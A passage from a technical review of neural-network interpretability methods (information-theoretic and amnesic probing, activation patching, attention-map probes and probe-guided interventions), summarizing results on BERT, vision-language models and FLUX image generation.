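Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property *T* and a vector *R*, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property. Any probe *q* provides a lower bound:

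$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \ \geq\ H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about *T* before seeing the vector, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy. If the door is on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A linear probe with an error of 0.6 bits shows that the vector holds at least 0.4 bits of information about the door's position. A neural network probe with an error of 0.1 bits shows that the same vector holds at least 0.9 bits. On this definition, the more accurate probe is always better, and the choice between "the vector encodes it" and "the probe learned it" is, in their words, a "false dichotomy".

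Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove that the same definition has an awkward consequence. Processing an input can't add information about it, so if a network produces different vectors for every sentence, a sentence's vectors together hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and nothing about the network. The argument also applies to photographs, since the pixels already determine where the door is. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should work out how to define and measure ease of extraction, which many users of simple probes already had in mind.

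They also object that selectivity penalizes memorization, although memory is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its probe scored 74.48 percent on a control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real task, even though other tests in the paper suggested that this probe learned little by itself. Hewitt and Liang's figures support the objection. The same kind of linear probe scored 75.7 percent on the control task with the untrained vectors and 65.2 percent with ELMo's second layer, so control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

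Part of the dispute is about measurement. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), selectivity and the criterion of Pimentel and colleagues have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy. When selectivity was based on accuracy, as it originally was, the two criteria ranked probes quite differently, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.16 in three languages. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise that combines the probe's errors and complexity into one measure, the length of the message needed to transmit the labels. By this measure, a property is easier to extract if a simple probe finds it accurately.

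Better controls make it clearer what information a vector contains, but they can't show what the model does with that information. In the two-number model, a fully selective probe would decode the colour of the door whether or not the model used it.

### Properties that the task doesn't require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built training sets in which a given property could not help a model do its task. They trained recurrent networks and simpler models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were past tense. Tense then can't distinguish the answers, so learning it would not improve the model's accuracy. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large samples with mixed tenses.

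Probes detected tense almost equally well whether the models were trained only on past-tense sentences or on a mix of tenses. For one of the recurrent networks, accuracy was 82.8 percent after past-tense training and 82.9 percent after mixed training, where guessing gives 50 percent. The results were similar when the training sentences all had the same subject number, singular or plural (78.8 percent, versus 79.5 with mixed training), and when they all had the same object number (75.5 versus 76.1).

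Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent in a network trained on the full data. A vision-language transformer that starts from a pre-trained language model and image encoder raises the same problem, because a probe may find information that these parts already contained before they were combined.

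Even with random word vectors, the probes did better than chance, and a test with artificial strings produced the same effect. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, which is another exclusive-or problem. The researchers inserted a *c* into half the strings at random. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Shortening the network's vectors made the *c* harder to detect but left accuracy on the task unchanged, so spare capacity may be one reason networks retain irrelevant details. The longest vectors in this test had 600 numbers, fewer than BERT's 768.

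### Removing a property

If a model uses a property, removing it should change the model's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. They first train a linear probe. If its direction is *w*, they subtract the part of each vector *h* that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

In the model that ignores the door's colour, the colour probe has direction (0, 1), so removing that direction turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1, 0)$ and leaves the answer unchanged. In a real network, a new probe can often find the property again in another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeat the step until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label. They then pass the altered vectors through the rest of the model and measure its accuracy on its own task. As a control, they remove the same number of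 random directions.

The test measured how often BERT still predicted the right word after information was removed from its final vectors. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94 percent of the time, because the word was visible in the input in this experiment.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
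| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could tell where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not lower the model's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to establish much. Phrase boundaries may still matter earlier in the model, since removing the information from middle layers lowered accuracy somewhat when the word was hidden.

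The effect also varied between parts of speech. In the version with hidden words, removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced accuracy on words such as "the" from 82.3 to 16.6 percent, but on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent. BERT then predicted words like "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a".

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because removing them meant removing 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions hurt performance nearly as much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random removal hurt performance more than targeted removal for both grammatical relations and the 45 parts of speech.

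They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the one running from the average vector of that label's examples to the average of all the others. Removing the 41 directions for grammatical relations lowered word accuracy from 94.1 to 79.5 percent, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0. LEACE, which guarantees that no linear information about the property remains, lowered word accuracy to 86.8 percent. BERT does appear to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 87.

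These methods remove only what a linear probe can find, so exclusive-or information survives them. The exclusive-or example also shows that a model can use information that a linear probe detects no better than chance, although Elazar and colleagues argue that chance-level probe performance rules out use. Unchanged behaviour after the removal doesn't prove that the model ignored a property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that the same information may reach the output from another token or by another route.

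### Activation patching

Deletion tests change the input, and amnesic probing erases a property from a vector. Activation patching replaces a vector with one the same model computed for another input. The researcher runs the model on a source image and saves the vector $h_{s,i}^{\ell}$ of token *i* after layer ℓ. During a second run, on a target image, the researcher overwrites the vector at the same place,

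$$h_{t,i}^{\ell} \leftarrow h_{s,i}^{\ell}$$

and lets the remaining layers continue as usual. If the output moves towards the answer for the source image, the copied vector influences the answer. Nobody has to train a classifier or name a property, although the researcher must choose the pair of images, the token and the layer.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the technique to models that combine images and text. It adds enough random noise to all image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. With Δ as the logit of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, the effect of the restored component is

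$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$$

If Δ is 3 with the clean photograph, −1 with the noise and 1 after restoring one layer's attention module, the module's effect is 2. The noise lowered Δ by 4, so restoring this module alone recovers half of the drop.

### A transformer that counts

Huang and Chang (2025) applied activation patching and linear probes to the same transformer in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They took ViT-B/32, a 12-layer, image-only model already trained to classify photographs, and trained it further to count black shapes on an empty background. Each shape was a square that filled exactly one patch or a rectangle that filled three. There were 100 images for each count from 1 to 10, and the trained model counted correctly in all of them, including the quarter held out for testing.

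The main experiments used an image with a square and a rectangle, and a copy without the rectangle. The model answered 2 for the original and 1 for the copy. Vectors were then copied between the two runs, one layer at a time, in both directions. Separately, probes were trained to predict the count from an object token, a background token and [CLS] at every layer.

| Token | Layers where copying changed the count | Layers where probe accuracy first passed 90% |
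|---|---|---|
| Object in only one image (the rectangle) | early | final |
| Object in both images (the square) | middle | final |
| [CLS] | final | middle |

In the first row, copying the rectangle adds an object and copying the empty patches in its place removes one, because a token in the early layers mostly represents its own patch.

The result for the square is more surprising because the square was in both images. Copying its middle-layer vector from the two-object run still changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. The square's token must have held some information about the rest of the image, even though the probes recovered the count only weakly from object tokens in these layers. In the final layers, the probes recovered the count with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying the tokens no longer changed anything.

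The mismatch was different for [CLS], where probe accuracy rose above 90 percent in the middle layers but copying the vector changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens into [CLS], and what [CLS] receives later outweighs the copied vector. By the final layers this transfer has ended, so the count left in the object tokens is no longer passed on. They call this account preliminary.

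Part of the result follows from the model's design. A standard model of this kind computes its answer from [CLS] alone, so the object tokens can't affect the answer after the last layer. The evidence that doesn't follow from the design comes from earlier layers.

Images with more objects help explain how a token can affect the model's answer without revealing the count. Huang and Chang removed three squares from an image of four objects, leaving only a rectangle. Copying the rectangle's vectors from the complete image in the seventh to ninth layers raised the answer from 1 to 2. Copying one square's vectors as well raised it to 3 in the seventh and eighth layers, but copying those of the rectangle and two squares never restored the answer to 4. The middle-layer tokens therefore seem to hold a rough signal that the image contains other objects. That signal is enough to change the answer from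 1 to 2, but the probe had to choose the exact number from ten possibilities. A probe that only distinguished one object from more than one might have done much better.

The patterns held in all 20 pairs of images tested. Huang and Chang warn that patching alone also misleads, because it identifies tokens that influence the answer but doesn't show whether they hold reliable information about the count or only pass on an intermediate signal. In this study, the probes and the incomplete counts showed that the signal was rough.

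The evidence comes from one small model and an artificial task. Every shape lined up with the patch grid, so each object had its own tokens, whereas a door in a photograph covers parts of many patches and may be half hidden by a wardrobe. The task also had no text, so no question could make one object relevant and another irrelevant. The study shows that decodability and influence can differ in a trained transformer, but not how often they differ in models that answer questions about photographs.

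### Patching in models that combine images and text

The choice of tokens matters even more in these models. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine of them on cases where the picture conflicts with what the model would predict from language alone. Replacing the text tokens' vectors at a chosen layer changed the answer in 0 to 2 percent of cases. In LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, replacing the image tokens' vectors reproduced 97 to 101 percent of the effect of replacing all the vectors, but in Qwen2-VL it reproduced only 70 percent.

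Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, looked for answers that a model encodes but doesn't use. The study examined wrong answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B to yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer and needs no trained probe. In 68 to 91 percent of the errors, the correct answer was the most probable word in at least one middle layer. Patching whole layers at a single token almost never corrected the error, with a best result of 1 in 50 for InternVL3. Patching single attention heads had an effect only in InternVL3, where Zhang traced it to one head in layer 20.

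When the model wrongly answered "no", the correct "yes" ranked highest in a middle layer at least 95 percent of the time, but when it wrongly answered "yes", the correct "no" ranked highest less than 5 percent of the time. Both halves of this finding are weaker than they look, because the same pattern would appear if the middle layers favoured "yes" for every picture.

The patching test has a similar problem. To correct a wrong "no", Zhang copied a vector from an example where "no" was the right answer, and counted a success only if the output changed to "yes". If the copied vector represents "no" and the model uses it, the output should stay "no". The test would therefore produce few successes whether or not the model uses the vector. Copying from an example with the answer "yes" would be more informative. Zhang excluded such pairs because the copied vector might make the model answer "yes",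 but that would be evidence that the model uses the information in the vector.

When a probe recovers the correct answer but the model answers wrongly, the information may still have reached the model's output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Let the correct answer *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the final vector hold *Z*, and let the logits for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and *Z* − 2. The second logit is always negative, so the model always answers 0. This is wrong whenever *Z* is 1, and a probe of the final vector recovers the correct answer every time. But the second logit is −2 when *Z* is 0 and −1 when *Z* is 1, so the correct answer can also be recovered from the output scores.

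Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments with language models also show why a successful intervention can be hard to interpret. Pythia-1.4B had to recall which of several listed items belonged to a given name. Shifting its internal vectors towards the answer a probe had decoded corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random shift of the same size corrected 21. The probe's direction therefore has a specific effect, but they caution that the unmodified model may not use it.

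The two-number model can be changed to show how this happens. Let the score for "right" be

$$s = 3x_1 + \max(0,\ x_2 - 10)$$

and suppose that both numbers always lie between −1 and 1 for real photographs. The second term is then always zero, and the colour of the door never affects the answer. If a researcher adds 20 to $x_2$, the second term becomes at least 9 and the model answers "right" wherever the door is. Patching with a vector from another photograph avoids this particular error, because it keeps $x_2$ within its normal range.

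## What happens when both are applied to the same model?

Suppose a model correctly chooses whether a sphere in a picture is to the "left" or "right" of a cube. When researchers add "behind" as a third option for the same picture, the model switches to "behind". *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines such failures with attention maps, probes and activation patching.

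### Failures after adding an option

Ma and colleagues tested nine open models from the LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL families, with one to eight billion parameters. They rendered three sets of 2,000 pictures, each showing one object to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. They presented the answer options in every possible order and counted a picture as solved only if the model was right every time, which meant two correct answers for two options and six for three.

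The closer study covered the clearest failures. Each case combines one model, one set of pictures, a true relation, a wrong option and an added option. A case qualified if the model got every picture right with the first two options and its score fell by at least 80 percentage points when the third was added. Seven of the models produced 55 such cases.

In these cases the average score fell from 100 percent to 2.2 percent, but the strict scoring exaggerates the drop, since the models still answered more than half of the individual prompts correctly. They got 72 percent of the prompts wrong when the added word was option A, 31 percent when it was option B and 24 percent when it was option C.

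### The attention maps and the probe

Ma and colleagues tested whether the added word drew attention away from the objects. They took questions that the model answered correctly with two options but wrongly with three, and compared the last token's attention to the image patches in the two versions. The attention maps had an average correlation of 0.978. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the region around the two objects received 34 percent of the attention to the image when the answer was wrong and 25 percent when it was right.

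The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because attention maps of the same picture can resemble each other when certain patches receive large weights regardless of the question. Ma and colleagues subtracted this common pattern from the maps they printed but not from the maps they correlated. In Qwen2-VL-2B and InternVL2.5-1B, only 3 to 4 percent of the attention fell on the objects. In the two cases where the paper reports the share expected from an even spread, it was 10 to 14 percent. A map of the last token's attention to the patches also leaves out information that reaches that token through the question tokens.

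The probe gave a clearer result. For each model, Ma and colleagues trained a linear probe to decode the true relation from the last token's vector, using 800 prompts that the model had answered correctly. They then tested the probe on 7,443 prompts that had pictures of other scenes and for which the model had chosen the added word.

| Probe | Accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|
| Real pictures | 0.998 |
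| Real pictures, shuffled training labels | 0.245 |
| Blank pictures | 0.137 |
| Guessing | 0.250 |

The model answered every training prompt with the true relation, so the probe could have learned to decode the answer instead of the relation. In that case it would have returned "behind" for the prompts the model got wrong, but it returned the true relation. Its accuracy was already above 0.92 after the first layer. The relation is easy to decode from these pictures because each set shows the same two objects a fixed distance apart. The low scores for position in earlier probing studies came from scenes with more objects.

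Together, the maps and the probe make it unlikely that the model stopped attending to the objects or lost the relation between them. But both results are nearly the same whether the model answers correctly or not, so neither can explain why it picks "behind".

### Finding the cause

Changing the added word was more informative. The strict score fell by an average of 16.7 points when the third option was "quartz", "violin" or "lantern", compared with 97.8 points when it was a spatial word. The irrelevant words accounted for 1.3 percent of the errors in the first case, while the added spatial words accounted for 97.7 percent in the second.

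The failure also occurs with only two options. Ma and colleagues replaced the wrong option with the added one, so a model that had solved "left or right" now had to choose between "left" and "behind". The average strict score was 16.3 percent, and half the scores were 0.2 percent or less. The models seem to have already had a strong bias towards particular words, which the original pair of options didn't reveal.

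In these models the image encoder never receives the question, so its output is the same however many options there are. The difference in answers between the two prompts must therefore arise in the language model. To find the layers involved, Ma and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the two-option prompt into the three-option prompt. This had little effect in the early layers but corrected all the answers from about 60 percent of the way through the network. Copying in the other direction began to make correct answers wrong at about 64 percent.

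Patching is expected to work in the last layers, because a vector close to the output largely determines the answer. The more useful finding is that a probe can decode the relation from the last token after one layer, but copying that token's vector doesn't determine the answer until more than halfway through the model. A researcher who used only the probe would have had no reason to look at the later layers.

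In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues compared the internal vectors at the added word's own token for a spatial word and an irrelevant one, found the numbers that differed most, and set them to zero. In InternVL2-1B, zeroing 100 of the 896 numbers in the residual stream at layer 5 raised accuracy from zero to above 80 percent. Zeroing random numbers had much less effect. After layer 13, even zeroing the whole vector didn't help, because the signal had already moved to the last token.

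This experiment locates the source of the error, but it may correct the answer just by removing an option. Erasing the numbers that distinguish "behind" from "violin" might make "behind" as meaningless to the model as "violin", which would again leave only "left" and "right" to choose from. The effect also varied between models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy never rose above 70 percent, however many numbers the researchers erased.

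### Repairing the language model

If the fault is in the language model, training that part alone should correct it. Ma and colleagues rendered new pictures of a single pair of objects, a ring and a pyramid, and made 81,600 training examples, each with a correct answer letter $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other:

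$$\Delta = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\Delta_{\text{new}} - \Delta_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the picture with its question, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.2. The loss falls as the trained model favours the correct letter more strongly than the original did. Every spatial word was the correct answer as often as the wrong one, so the model couldn't reduce the loss by favouring or avoiding "behind". Training changed only small matrices added to the language model, and the image encoder stayed frozen.

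On the 55 cases, the score rose from 2.2 to 91.7 percent with three options and stayed at 99.9 percent with two. The score with four options rose from 27.8 to 62.1 percent, averaged over the seven models that produced these cases and six sets of pictures, including three public ones. Adding an instruction to the prompt barely helped. Telling the models to look carefully brought the score on the 55 cases to 8.5 percent, telling them to eliminate wrong options first brought it to 4.3 percent, and telling them to choose the option that best matched the spatial relation brought it to 10.7 percent.

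The repair confirms that the image encoder's output contained enough information for the right answer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker evidence about where the fault lay, because a language model can also learn to make better use of a poor visual signal. The account may not extend beyond multiple-choice questions. When the researchers removed the options and asked for a one-word answer, one LLaVA model wrote "right" for all 1,500 pictures whose correct answer was "front".

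### Wrong answers despite the right evidence

Other studies have found the same mismatch when a picture contradicts what is familiar. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used altered pictures, such as animals with three legs. Linear probes could decode the altered detail from the image encoder, and the final-layer attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell on the right part of the picture, but models still tended to give the familiar answer.

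*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced such errors through the layers by training a separate neural-network probe at each layer to predict a count from 1 to 9. Among wrong answers in which a Qwen model gave the familiar count, 49.8 percent for the 3-billion-parameter version and 62.5 percent for the 7-billion one had a reliable probe at some middle layer that gave the true count a probability above one half. Later layers then favoured the familiar count. In the remaining errors, the true count was never this clearly decodable, so a bias in the later layers may not be the whole explanation.

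If a model attends to the right evidence and still fails, making that evidence more prominent might help. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) tested this by highlighting for the model the regions that its deep layers attended to. Answers improved without further training. The attention maps thus helped locate evidence that the model had not fully used.

### Probes trained on attention maps

A researcher can also use an attention map as the input to a probe. Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-VL-4B in a student project at ETH Zurich, *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*. They drew 5,424 pictures of two to five coloured shapes, some connected by arrows, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about them. For each question, they averaged the attention maps over the 32 heads in each of the 36 layers, giving one map per layer. They then trained linear probes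 on these maps.

The probe results did not match the model's accuracy in answering questions. The model gave the right direction of an arrow 92.1 percent of the time, but the probes for direction did little better than guessing. It correctly answered only 51.2 percent of the questions about which objects were connected, yet the probes decoded the connections comparatively well.

The result for direction may arise because an arrow covers nearly the same patches whichever way it points, so the model can attend to the same places in both cases. The information it copies from those patches is in the value vectors, which an attention map leaves out. Averaging over the heads may also have hidden a few heads that respond to direction. The result for connections is less contradictory than it seems, because Geetha and colleagues split complex questions into several simpler labels and trained a probe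 on each. Detecting a connection is easier than picking the right pair of objects from a list.

Geetha and colleagues also redrew the pictures with one shape or arrow missing. Accuracy fell from 96.7 to 74.1 percent for counting and from 92.1 to 76.4 percent for arrow direction, which they attribute to a mixture of vision and learned biases. They don't specify whether they updated the correct answers to fit the new pictures. If they didn't, a model that counted the remaining shapes correctly would have been marked wrong.

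Probes can also use attention maps to predict whether an answer is correct. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained probes to do this for LLaVA-1.5 on yes-or-no questions about objects. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. A neural network given the attention maps from all 32 layers had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.956 for a probe on the internal vectors of the best layer. But a linear probe on the last layer's vectors reached only 0.620, so internal vectors do not outperform attention maps for every combination of layer and probe.

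In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared how well the two sources predict correct answers with how much the model relies on them. Across 3,090 examples from three models, the number of clusters in the attention map had a correlation of 0.001 with correctness, so a model was no more likely to be right when its attention was concentrated in one compact region than when it was scattered. Yet hiding the 30 percent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

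By contrast, the probes predicted correctness well on some tasks, but switching off the five units that mattered most to LLaVA's probe lowered the model's accuracy by just 2 points, or 4 questions out of 200. Switching off ten such units in PaliGemma had almost no effect. The effect of hiding patches is harder to judge, because hiding an equally large random part of the picture might also have reduced accuracy.

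### Tracing a probe's score back through the model

Attribution usually starts from the score of an output word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the score of a probe instead, and calls this concept-targeted attribution. The study used two small text-only models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, so its results don't involve images.

Their probe for a property such as toxicity is the difference between the average vector of toxic texts, $\mu^+$, and that of harmless ones, $\mu^-$, scaled to length 1. The probe's score for a vector *x* is its product with this direction:

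$$\theta = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert}, \qquad S = \theta \cdot x$$

To trace the score, the method replaces each feed-forward network with a transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates its output as a sum of a few active features:

$$\text{output} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

$f_i$ is how active feature *i* is, and $d_i$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. Its direct contribution to the probe's score is therefore $f_i\,(\theta \cdot d_i)$, where $\theta$ is the probe's direction. For example, if $f_i$ is 4 and $\theta \cdot d_i$ is 0.5, the feature adds 2 to the score. The same feature adds nothing directly to the next word's score if its vector is at right angles to that word's output vector. Features also influence later features. The method follows these links with the attention weights held fixed and produces a graph of the features that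 account for most of the probe's score.

Palit and colleagues built two graphs for each of 50 prompts per property, one for the probe's score and one for the most probable next word. They removed features found in only one graph, or in both, and reran the model. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
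|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next word's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the features specific to the probe does not change the next word, and removing those specific to the next word has almost no effect on the probe. A probe alone would have shown that toxicity is decodable, but explaining only the next word would have missed most of the features that make it decodable.

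Palit and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms are separable. This conclusion is limited by the last row of the table, where the shared features matter to the toxicity score at least as much as the specific ones. Part of the separation also follows from the procedure, because a feature is specific to the probe only if it contributed too little to the next word to appear in the other graph. Removing it should seldom change that word. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether the graphs are accurate, but a weaker test of whether the model keeps the two processes separate.

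The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features changed a quarter of the next words. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them didn't change the truthfulness score. That model had hardly any representation of truthfulness to separate, since the probe was only 55.2 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and its graph had about 11 features of its own.

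The graphs are perhaps most useful for checking what a probe responds to. The toxicity score depended heavily on two features in the first layer, one active on insults about intelligence and the other on swear words and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews. One of the main features for truthfulness responded to place names, which were common in the training statements. A label such as "truthfulness" can therefore be broader than what the probe detects, and the probe's accuracy wouldn't show this.

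*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version of the idea. A linear probe's score is a sum over its inputs, so the method can divide it among attention heads and then among the words those heads draw on. Something similar should be possible for images, because the relevance maps of Chefer and colleagues work for any score that has gradients. They could be computed for a probe's score for "the door is on the right" instead of the score of the word "right". If the resulting map highlighted a wardrobe instead of the door and the bed, the probe would probably be relying on how bedrooms are usually furnished.

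### Using probes to choose where to intervene

Image generation reverses the task of answering questions about an image, because the model is given text and must produce a matching picture. FLUX.1-Dev refines random noise into an image in steps, processing words and image patches in one sequence where they can attend to each other. When asked for a car and a book, it sometimes leaves one out. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, used probes to find attention heads whose activity indicates the omission.

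Each of the model's 1,368 heads had its own linear probe. The probe took the key vector of an object's word, such as "book", partway through generation and predicted whether the object would appear in the finished picture. The best head reached 91.0 percent accuracy, and the 300 best all exceeded 80 percent.

Baek and colleagues then changed the key vectors in those 300 heads during the first half of the generation steps:

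$$k \leftarrow k + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

The direction θ runs from the average key vector of objects that appeared to that of objects that were missing. The factor σ is the standard deviation of the key vectors along this direction, and α was 5. The shift makes an object's word more like the word for a missing object, and the model then draws the object more often. The table shows the percentage of pictures that contained all the requested objects.

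| Heads and direction | Two objects | Four objects | Six objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81 | 44 | 18 |
| 300 lowest-scoring heads | 81 | 47 | 15 |
| 300 random heads | 82 | 55 | 17 |
| All heads | 90 | 50 | 32 |
| 300 highest-scoring heads | 92 | 64 | 40 |
| Same heads, random direction | 84 | 53 | 30 |
| Same heads, opposite direction | 72 | 15 | 2 |

Changing the highest-scoring heads worked much better than changing the lowest-scoring ones, so in this case probe accuracy helped predict where an intervention would matter. Changing all the heads was usually less effective than changing the best 300. Some of the benefit isn't specific to the direction, though, since a random direction raised the figure for six objects from 18 to 30 percent.

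In another test, Baek and colleagues regenerated 100 failed pictures. Shifting the vectors of the word for a missing object made that object appear in 70 of them, while shifting those of words for objects already present made it appear in only 14. This is strong evidence that the effect depends on which word is shifted. It doesn't establish that the unmodified model corrects omissions in this way, because a shift of five standard deviations takes the vectors far outside their normal range. The intervention also sometimes produced more copies of an object than the prompt asked for.

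Heads can also be chosen without probes. In *Understanding Unified VLMs*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied Janus and Muddit, which can each generate and describe images. They ran each model with the normal prompt or image and with an altered one, and ranked the heads by how much their activity changed. They call this probing, although it involves no classifier. In Janus, the rankings for different prompts had an average correlation of 0.970, so the same heads respond strongly whatever the picture is about.

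The ranking shows that a head responds to the prompt but not how it uses the prompt, so Luo and colleagues also examined attention maps. Top-ranked heads linked a word, such as the name of an object, to the matching part of the picture, while the attention of bottom-ranked heads was diffuse. Luo and colleagues also found that strengthening the top heads' response to the prompt, or weakening that of the bottom heads, improved the generated images. The maps come from a few selected heads, so establishing how regular this attention pattern is would require a measurement over all heads, like the one Aflalo and colleagues made using outlines of people.
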